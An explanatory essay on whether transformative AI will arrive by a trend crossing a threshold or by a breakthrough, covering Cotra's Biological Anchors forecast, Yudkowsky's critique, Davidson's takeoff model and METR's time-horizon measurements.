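# Will transformative AI arrive when a trend crosses a threshold, or through a breakthrough?

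## What does it mean for transformative AI to arrive by trend or by breakthrough?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual route to it is human-level AI, which current forecasts mostly place between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog essay that looks back at a well-known forecast from 2020. Forecasters disagree partly about numbers, such as how fast computing power will grow, and partly about what kind of event they are predicting. Some expect transformative AI to arrive once a quantity that grows every year is large enough, so they estimate the date by extending a curve. Others think today's AI lacks something that only a discovery can supply, and that no existing curve shows when the discovery will come.

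Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an example of arrival by trend. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they drew a straight line through the recent rate of AI progress, which reaches a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027. This means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would pick it, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

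Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had spoken in January about much the same destination, but he focused on problems still to solve. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, meaning AI that goes on learning from what it does. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports the phrase "goldfish brain" for today's AI, which can look something up but loses the knowledge after the session because the model stays the same. Hassabis also lists long-term planning as an unsolved problem. Extending a trend gives a date directly, whereas estimating a date from a list of unsolved problems also requires a guess about how long the solutions will take.

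*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists two achievements by AI among its examples from before the end of December 2026. AI had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in a finite time, and it had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

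### The basic terms

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI using the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the yardstick. Because readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars.

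The definition is still loose. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, gave examples such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone reply in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to cause change on that scale. Two forecasters could agree on which AI systems will exist in 2035 and still disagree about whether transformative AI will have arrived by then.

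Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at roughly the median human's performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and they allow that it might turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Conversely, a system that did all the work of human scientists in one important field might transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

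Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 a newer design could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with about 44 times fewer operations.

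Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year, spending about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. This measure treats a good idea as if it were extra hardware. That does no harm when the idea cuts the computation needed for training to a third, but it works badly when no amount of hardware could substitute for the idea. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether AI still needs an idea of the second kind.

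A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its compute. In a simple version the error L depends on compute C alone:

L(C) = E + a / C^b

Here E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate a and b from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the removable error. We can't tell from the formula how low the error must go before a model can do a scientist's job. Genewein and colleagues say the main uncertainty about scaling is how an increase in scale translates into capabilities.

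### The two views

The trend-crossing view holds that transformative AI arrives when a steadily growing quantity passes a threshold. Call the quantity X(t) and the threshold K. The date of arrival is then the first time t at which X(t) is at least K. If X stands at X₀ today and grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait in years is

T = log(K / X₀) / log(g)

Suppose X is effective compute, it grows tenfold a year, and transformative AI needs a million times what the largest training runs use now. Transformative AI would then arrive in six years. If compute grows only fourfold a year, it would take about ten. If growth is tenfold but the threshold estimate is a thousand times too low, the date slips by only three years. All the uncertainty about the date comes from the growth rate, g, and the threshold, K.

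Forecasters have tried several quantities for X. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, used effective compute, and others use the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They subtracted one from that factor, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and extended the doublings until the speedup reached the level they would expect from AI that a company would rather keep than its human engineers. They were unhappy with time horizons partly because they could not say what horizon would be enough for such AI, or whether any finite horizon would be.

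If no finite value of X is enough, the curve can rise indefinitely without crossing a threshold. On the breakthrough view, transformative AI arrives when the last necessary discovery is made, and no present curve tracks when that will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Biological Anchors along these lines. He expected some shift in method that would not count as algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with airplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

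The uncertainty about a breakthrough lies in its hazard rate, the chance that the discovery comes in the next year given that it has not come already. Ten years of growth on a steady trend bring a fixed threshold ten years closer, but if the hazard rate is constant, ten years without the discovery leave the expected wait unchanged.

Both views can be put in the same notation, and Cotra came close to doing so. Alongside steady algorithmic progress, she considered "breakthrough" progress, which would take the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or impossible down to "broadly feasible". Such a breakthrough would bring K down from a level that was out of reach. She also reserved 10% of her forecast's probability for the case in which every threshold she had considered was far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. The two camps can therefore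 agree that compute matters while disagreeing about whether known methods, with ordinary improvements, have a threshold that anyone can afford to reach.

### Cause, predictability and suddenness

People who argue about trends and breakthroughs often mix three questions: what the arrival of transformative AI depends on, whether anyone can predict its date, and whether its effects would be sudden. Answering one doesn't settle the others, even though a trend sounds predictable and gradual and a breakthrough sounds unpredictable and sudden.

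Transformative AI's arrival can depend on a trend and still be hard to date. Cotra's Biological Anchors assumed steady growth in effective compute, and that growth occurred. But according to Astral Codex Ten, her headline date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she assumed algorithms were improving much more slowly than they were.

People can also forecast a date while believing that a discovery is still missing. Hassabis, who has listed problems that remain unsolved, expected AGI within two to three years when he spoke in October 2026, as reported by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He may be wrong about the timing, but his views are consistent. Someone who knows a field well can think that an unsolved problem will probably be solved soon because many capable people are working on it and several approaches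 look promising.

Open Philanthropy remarks that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of that impact was still to come. Dating the revolution by its decisive inventions would give a much earlier year than dating it by wages or life expectancy. The "arrival" of transformative AI is ambiguous in the same way. Forecasters such as Cotra and the AI Futures Project estimate when the AI itself will be built, which is a separate question from how fast the world changes afterwards. There may not even be a single moment of change to date. Genewein and colleagues suspect that a series of transformative changes may be a more accurate picture than a single step when AGI is introduced.

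### Mixed positions

Many of the people quoted so far hold neither view in its pure form. A trend can itself consist of discoveries. According to Genewein and colleagues, the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many accumulated small changes, and less from a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On this view, nobody can foresee the next idea, but the total should grow at a steady rate. Similarly, an insurer can't tell whose house will burn down next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. The forecast still extrapolates a trend, and it holds as long as researchers keep finding small improvements at the same rate.

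Another position is that the trend will supply most of what transformative AI needs, but that one more discovery is also required. Transformative AI then arrives at whichever date is later, the crossing or the discovery. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that AGI will take more than the present recipe of training a large model on human-made data, fine-tuning it, and letting it reason at length when in use. They list continual learning among the missing ingredients. In heise's account of Hassabis's view, continual learning is one of several breakthroughs still to come. Genewein and colleagues, nearly all of them at Hassabis's company, instead class it among the "evolutions" of the current paradigm because a large community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. They keep the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures,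 which they call nearly impossible to predict. Whether a person counts as believing in a breakthrough can therefore depend on how large an advance must be to be called one.

The trend may also lead to AI that makes the discoveries. In Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the curve only has to reach a superhuman AI researcher, which can then look for whatever is still missing. Crossing this lower threshold raises the hazard rate, perhaps by a great deal. Such a forecast has to estimate both the date of the crossing and the time that automated research takes afterwards, and past data help much more with the date. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI that improves AI has no historical precedent to which a model could be fitted.

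Yudkowsky argued that if current methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then. On this view, either the trend or a breakthrough is enough, and transformative AI arrives through whichever comes first. The possibility of a breakthrough therefore moves the expected date earlier, but for someone who thinks the trend cannot succeed without a breakthrough, the same uncertainty about discoveries can only move it later. So a person's belief in breakthroughs does not by itself show whether they expect transformative AI early or late.

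## How do forecasters get a date from growing computing power?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that AI would match human intelligence by about 2010. He studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated from it that the whole brain performs roughly 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds to the year when the fastest machines would reach that speed. Supercomputers did so in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay that argues against this way of forecasting. Moravec had projected computer speeds almost exactly, but his threshold was wrong, because a computer as fast as a brain was not enough to produce human-level AI.

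Ajeya Cotra looked for a better threshold in her Biological Anchors report, which she announced in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) as a draft that might well contain errors. Moravec had compared the speed of a brain with the speed of a computer. But a modern neural network has to be trained before it can do anything, and training takes far more computation than running the finished model. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay, also called *Biological Anchors*, training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens or hundreds of years. Cotra therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it.

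### The anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) also started from the speed of the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle of that range, 10¹⁵, comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire about once a second and do roughly one operation each time. Cotra multiplied this by ten because she judged the network designs of 2020 somewhat less efficient than the brain. She therefore estimated that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", meaning a second of work at human speed.

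From the speed she worked out a size. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) each time they process an input, and human speed would require between 0.1 and 10 such passes a second. That led her to a central guess of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. She then used this formula:

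Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α estimated from earlier research on how much data larger networks need. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the model must act before it can learn whether it acted well. Alexander's examples are playing a slot machine, where the result comes in a second, and starting a company, where it may take ten years.

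Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer service calls could learn mostly from single words, because an ungrammatical sentence is bad whatever happens later in the call. But natural selection shaped some human abilities over whole generations, and a model might need similarly slow feedback to learn them. The compute required is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more compute. Cotra's central estimates run from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸, while Alexander's simplified version gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ for short, medium and long horizons. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, even 10³¹ FLOP amounts to 30 million years of experience.

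The remaining anchors take a more direct route from biology to a number:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second through a childhood and adolescence of about 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only a little more than GPT-3's training took.
- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any moment, each computing at about 10⁵ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹. (The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, since nematodes are so numerous that the rest hardly matter. A figure of 10⁴⁵ in Alexander's later retrospective does not match these factors.)
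- **Genome.** Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, so perhaps the genome's 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes are the right parameter count. With a long horizon this gives about 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra gave the medium-horizon network 30% of the weight, the short-horizon network 20% and the long-horizon network 15%. She gave the evolution and genome anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

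### From a threshold to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between that cost and actual spending. Spending on the largest training run would rise from at most a few million dollars to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

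Under these assumptions, spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year. Algorithmic progress at the middle of Cotra's range adds another factor of 1.32 a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. By 2040 the largest training run would cost about $180 billion and use 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithms would by then be 256 times as efficient as in 2020, so the run would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Training runs would therefore reach a threshold of 10³³ FLOP around 2040, and one a hundred times higher about five years later if spending can keep doubling.

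Cotra repeated this calculation across a wide range of values for each anchor and combined the results. She found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her 2020 view as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

In 2022 Alexander changed the weights, cut the maximum spending tenfold, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The small shift made the result look sturdier than it was, because the pessimistic changes hid the effect of faster algorithmic progress, the change that turned out to matter.

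Apart from the reserve of 10%, this calculation doesn't explicitly include breakthroughs, and only steady algorithmic progress brings the date forward each year. But some of the anchors implicitly require a breakthrough. A model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes would look nothing like any existing network, and nobody in 2020 knew how to build a machine that learns as much from 30 years of experience as a person does.

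Cotra argued more fundamentally that compute and understanding can replace each other. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or researchers could rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. On this view, a discovery only reduces the computing power needed for something already possible, and Alexander concluded that her rate of algorithmic progress already accounts for this. That follows only if discoveries bring small, regular reductions. A single idea that cut the requirement by a factor of a trillion would also fit this view, but forecasters could not predict its timing from a curve that halves every two or three years.

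### What happened to the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth assumptions of Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson with data from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander used that comparison in his 2026 audit at Astral Codex Ten. He found that both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. With that included, physical training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Their large error was in expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%, or threefold. Alexander estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year in total, against an expected 3.6-fold.

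The figure 3.6 appears twice there, once for measured physical compute and once for expected effective compute. The expected figure is only a rough average. Cotra's inputs give roughly sevenfold growth before 2025 and 2.5-fold afterwards, and the default settings of Davidson's model give about 2.5-fold. The gap between forecast and outcome is large whichever of these rates is used for the later years.

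Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion (10¹²) times as much effective compute as GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Correcting the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 10.7 shortens the wait from about 22 years to about 12, which, counting from 2020, moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would shorten the wait to about 13 years, and correcting only the growth of physical compute would shorten it to about 18.

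The same arithmetic gives a date for each anchor, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020:

| Anchor | Threshold (FLOP) | Crossed at 3.6× a year | Crossed at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2022 | 2021 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium-horizon network, genome | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

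The choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. The dates span 30 years at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. But the latest dates in the last column are too optimistic, because they require spending to keep pace. If spending rises 2.5-fold a year, a $1 million training budget becomes about $6 trillion after seventeen years. Growth showed no sign of falling short in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, AI chips used mainly by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters.

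Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not optimize directly for a model that did not exist, as they could for a narrow image benchmark. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

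Cotra's argument was sensible, but it led her to adjust the figure in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the easy improvements there, while many remained at the frontier. Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her estimate would still have been well below threefold progress.

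That figure is uncertain, and a forecaster who got this parameter badly wrong in 2020 could get it wrong again. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also says that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, but credits better data as well as new training techniques. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks threefold is too low for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities.

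Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and two critics objected to how she handled it. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her elaborate model depended on a few parameters, one of which came from a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had used single numbers for the key growth rates instead of ranges. Cotra gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's typical median forecast date, partly because the spread in her distribution came mostly from the anchors and hardly at all from the growth rates.

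### Davidson's model

Biological Anchors assumes that AI does not speed up its own development before the threshold. Davidson (2023) dropped that simplification in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He estimated the effective compute needed to train AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times more than the first. In his model, AI does a growing share of the work between those two levels, including the research that improves chips and algorithms.

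At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about seven years. Davidson expected it to take about three, according to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, because investment would rise and partial automation would speed up research. Adding this feedback to Cotra's approach moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Astral Codex Ten reports that when Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, he got a date of around 2030 for AGI. Faster growth alone moves the model's central date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³², a figure he worked back to from his judgment that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone gives 2032. The two changes together give late 2028, and including faster and slower scenarios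 brings the average to 2030.

So the 2030 date depends both on better growth data and on a judgment about how useful AI was in 2024 and how much further along the same curve it has to go. If 2024's systems were good at the easy 2.5% of research for reasons that do not extend to the rest, the revised threshold is too low, and more accurate data on chips and spending would not reveal the error.

### "The trick that never works"

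Yudkowsky thinks nobody can know the threshold. In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first but none of the other two. Available computing power is rising while the amount required is falling, so the two will presumably meet some day, but forecasters can't work out when from the first graph alone.

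Yudkowsky thinks biology cannot supply the missing threshold because machines and brains use computation so differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that if we knew as much about how brains and the first AGI use computation, a comparison in FLOP would look just as useless. He also thinks that combining several such comparisons, or putting wide error bars around them, does not help.

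Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian who tries to predict space travel. The Moon travels through space, so the Victorian uses its size as an anchor for how long a spaceship must be, at a deliberately rough 350 kilometers across. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 meters long, and ship length doubles every 18 years. At that rate, ships reach the anchor in 2052, so the Victorian predicts spaceships that year. Even if the growth rate is accurate, building longer ships doesn't help anyone discover the rocket.

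Yudkowsky objects to Cotra's allowance for better algorithms. If algorithms only double in efficiency every two or three years, he says, then methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players. He believes neither claim. In 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, so they couldn't make good use of extra hardware. The winners of Netflix's 2007 machine learning contest averaged 107 separate models because the field had no standard way to use more compute to make a single model better.

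All this suggests that the date is unknown, but not that it is early. In the essay, Yudkowsky separates his claim that biological estimates tell us very little from his belief that Cotra's dates were too late. He thought they were too late because knowledge mostly accumulates. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had no quicker route to AGI than rerunning evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, cut that by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected later ideas to cut it further. He declined to give a probability distribution but admitted that his behavior implied a median well before 2050.

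Moravec's forecast was too early because the next big idea in AI needed much more computation than he had allowed for. A new method can raise the amount of computation needed in practice as well as lower it.

He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The researcher Matthew Barnett checked a collection of past predictions, leaving out dates after 2100, and found that the median prediction was 25 years away. The coincidence is a reason to look for bias, but according to the audit, most of Cotra's error came from one input, and she had explained in the report how she chose it.

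### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerns assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics point out, but valued the method for limiting the plausible range of dates rather than for finding the year. He had already written in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an earlier summary for general readers, that the method's many assumptions make it less reliable.

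Karnofsky replied to the argument about watts that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses. He thinks both conditions roughly hold for computation. This is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts. It shows that more compute tends to bring more ability, but not that known methods would keep improving all the way to human level, which Yudkowsky disputes.

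Karnofsky also thought dramatically new methods were possible but saw no basis for confidently expecting one to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's advances for nearly a decade, and he suspected that researchers had switched paradigms more often in the past because those paradigms were making less progress.

Comparisons between natural and human designs partly persuaded Alexander. They usually find a gap of a few orders of magnitude, so a biological anchor can be badly wrong and still be useful. He also relied on the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough hardware to experiment with. Alexander sums this up as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear." If that is right, growing compute also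 makes the discoveries more likely in any given year, so a compute curve can help date them even though nobody knows what they will be.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked how this could be true when old chatbot programs would not match GPT-3 at any scale. Another researcher, Mark Xu, answered that each method has a range over which extra compute helps, and that new methods mainly extend this range. Paul Christiano, Cotra's main adviser on the report, had commissioned experiments with chess programs, and the results supported both researchers. With modern software, a player could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. But software looked much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could not use enough extra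 compute to get there.

Forecasting AGI resembles the 2015 question because both are about how to reach a level that no existing system has reached. For that kind of question, the chess results support Cotra's method less than the fiftyfold figure suggests.

### The record since 2020

Cotra has so far been closer to right than Yudkowsky about growth. Alexander has seen no sign of the shift in method that Yudkowsky expected. He finds only one change in the trends since 2020, around 2024, when reasoning models began to use more computation to answer questions and time horizons started to lengthen faster. Cotra's model did not include time horizons, and Alexander thinks the change was too small to explain her error. Correcting only her growth rates brings her forecast close to what many forecasters now believe.

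Yudkowsky was right about the direction, and luck played less of a part than this suggests. He argues in his essay that even a modest advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's dates if it made the computing power needed halve faster than every two years. Threefold progress a year halves it every seven or eight months. His example of such an advance was a better "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each input, although he did not expect it to be the one that mattered. Epoch AI lists improvements to that design among the techniques behind an efficient model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

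He was less successful with a more specific guess. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT's exact design and training method, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Today's systems are far better than GPT-4, but their developers also added extensive reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so they don't cleanly test his guess. Still, the additions needed were smaller than his essay led readers to expect.

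None of this shows where the threshold is. Six years of data have tested how fast effective compute grows, but they have tested only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Training runs passed its 10²⁴ FLOP years ago without producing transformative AI. Alexander says the other anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go, but that impression is weak support for any particular number. Better evidence may come by about 2030, when effective compute will have passed the short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome thresholds if it keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. Cotra gave those three anchors and the lifetime anchor 65 of the 90 percentage points she divided among all her anchors.

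## How do forecasters get a date from the length of tasks AI can do?

Some forecasters extrapolate a measure of AI ability rather than computing power, so they don't need a separate argument about what a given amount of computing power would let an AI do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It expresses an AI's ability as an amount of human working time, so a forecaster can ask when AI will be able to do work that takes a person a month or a year.

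### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. A computer scores the answers.

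To find out how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no timings.

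Each AI then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the length of the task for people, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The researchers choose h and β separately for each AI to match its results. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. An AI with an h of one hour and a β of 0.86, for example, would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

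Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The name "time horizon" misleads many people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can keep working, and that AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had varied results on the rest.

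The horizon also depends on which people METR times. The professionals were new to each problem. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. The AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Its horizon would therefore be several times shorter if METR measured it against people who already knew the software.

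### The trend so far

In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted trend has the horizon doubling every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for their length, every AI's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the line hardly changes.

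In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as the latest estimate from the old tasks. But the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024, when the trend seems to have become steeper, from 109 days to 89. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. Since the models themselves had not changed, the choice of tasks can affect the estimated growth rate too.

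The new collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. This soon became a problem as AI began completing the longest tasks. In early March, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66. Later that month, METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, which changed this estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks that anyone could look up online cut it to about seven hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

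METR therefore added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, not to the open-ended ones that AI still does badly.

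A growth rate means little unless all the horizons are measured on the same tasks. Comparing the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, a model from February, with the 27-hour horizon reported in November gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure. But those two horizons were measured on different tasks, and the first may well have been too high.

One forecast based on the trend can already be checked. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought she had been much too cautious (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

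### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters calculate the date the same way as for effective compute. They multiply the number of doublings still needed by the time each one takes to get the wait.

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-year horizon in about 22 months, around the fall of 2028. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030. The table gives the wait from November 2026 for other thresholds.

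| Length of task | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months | 81 months |

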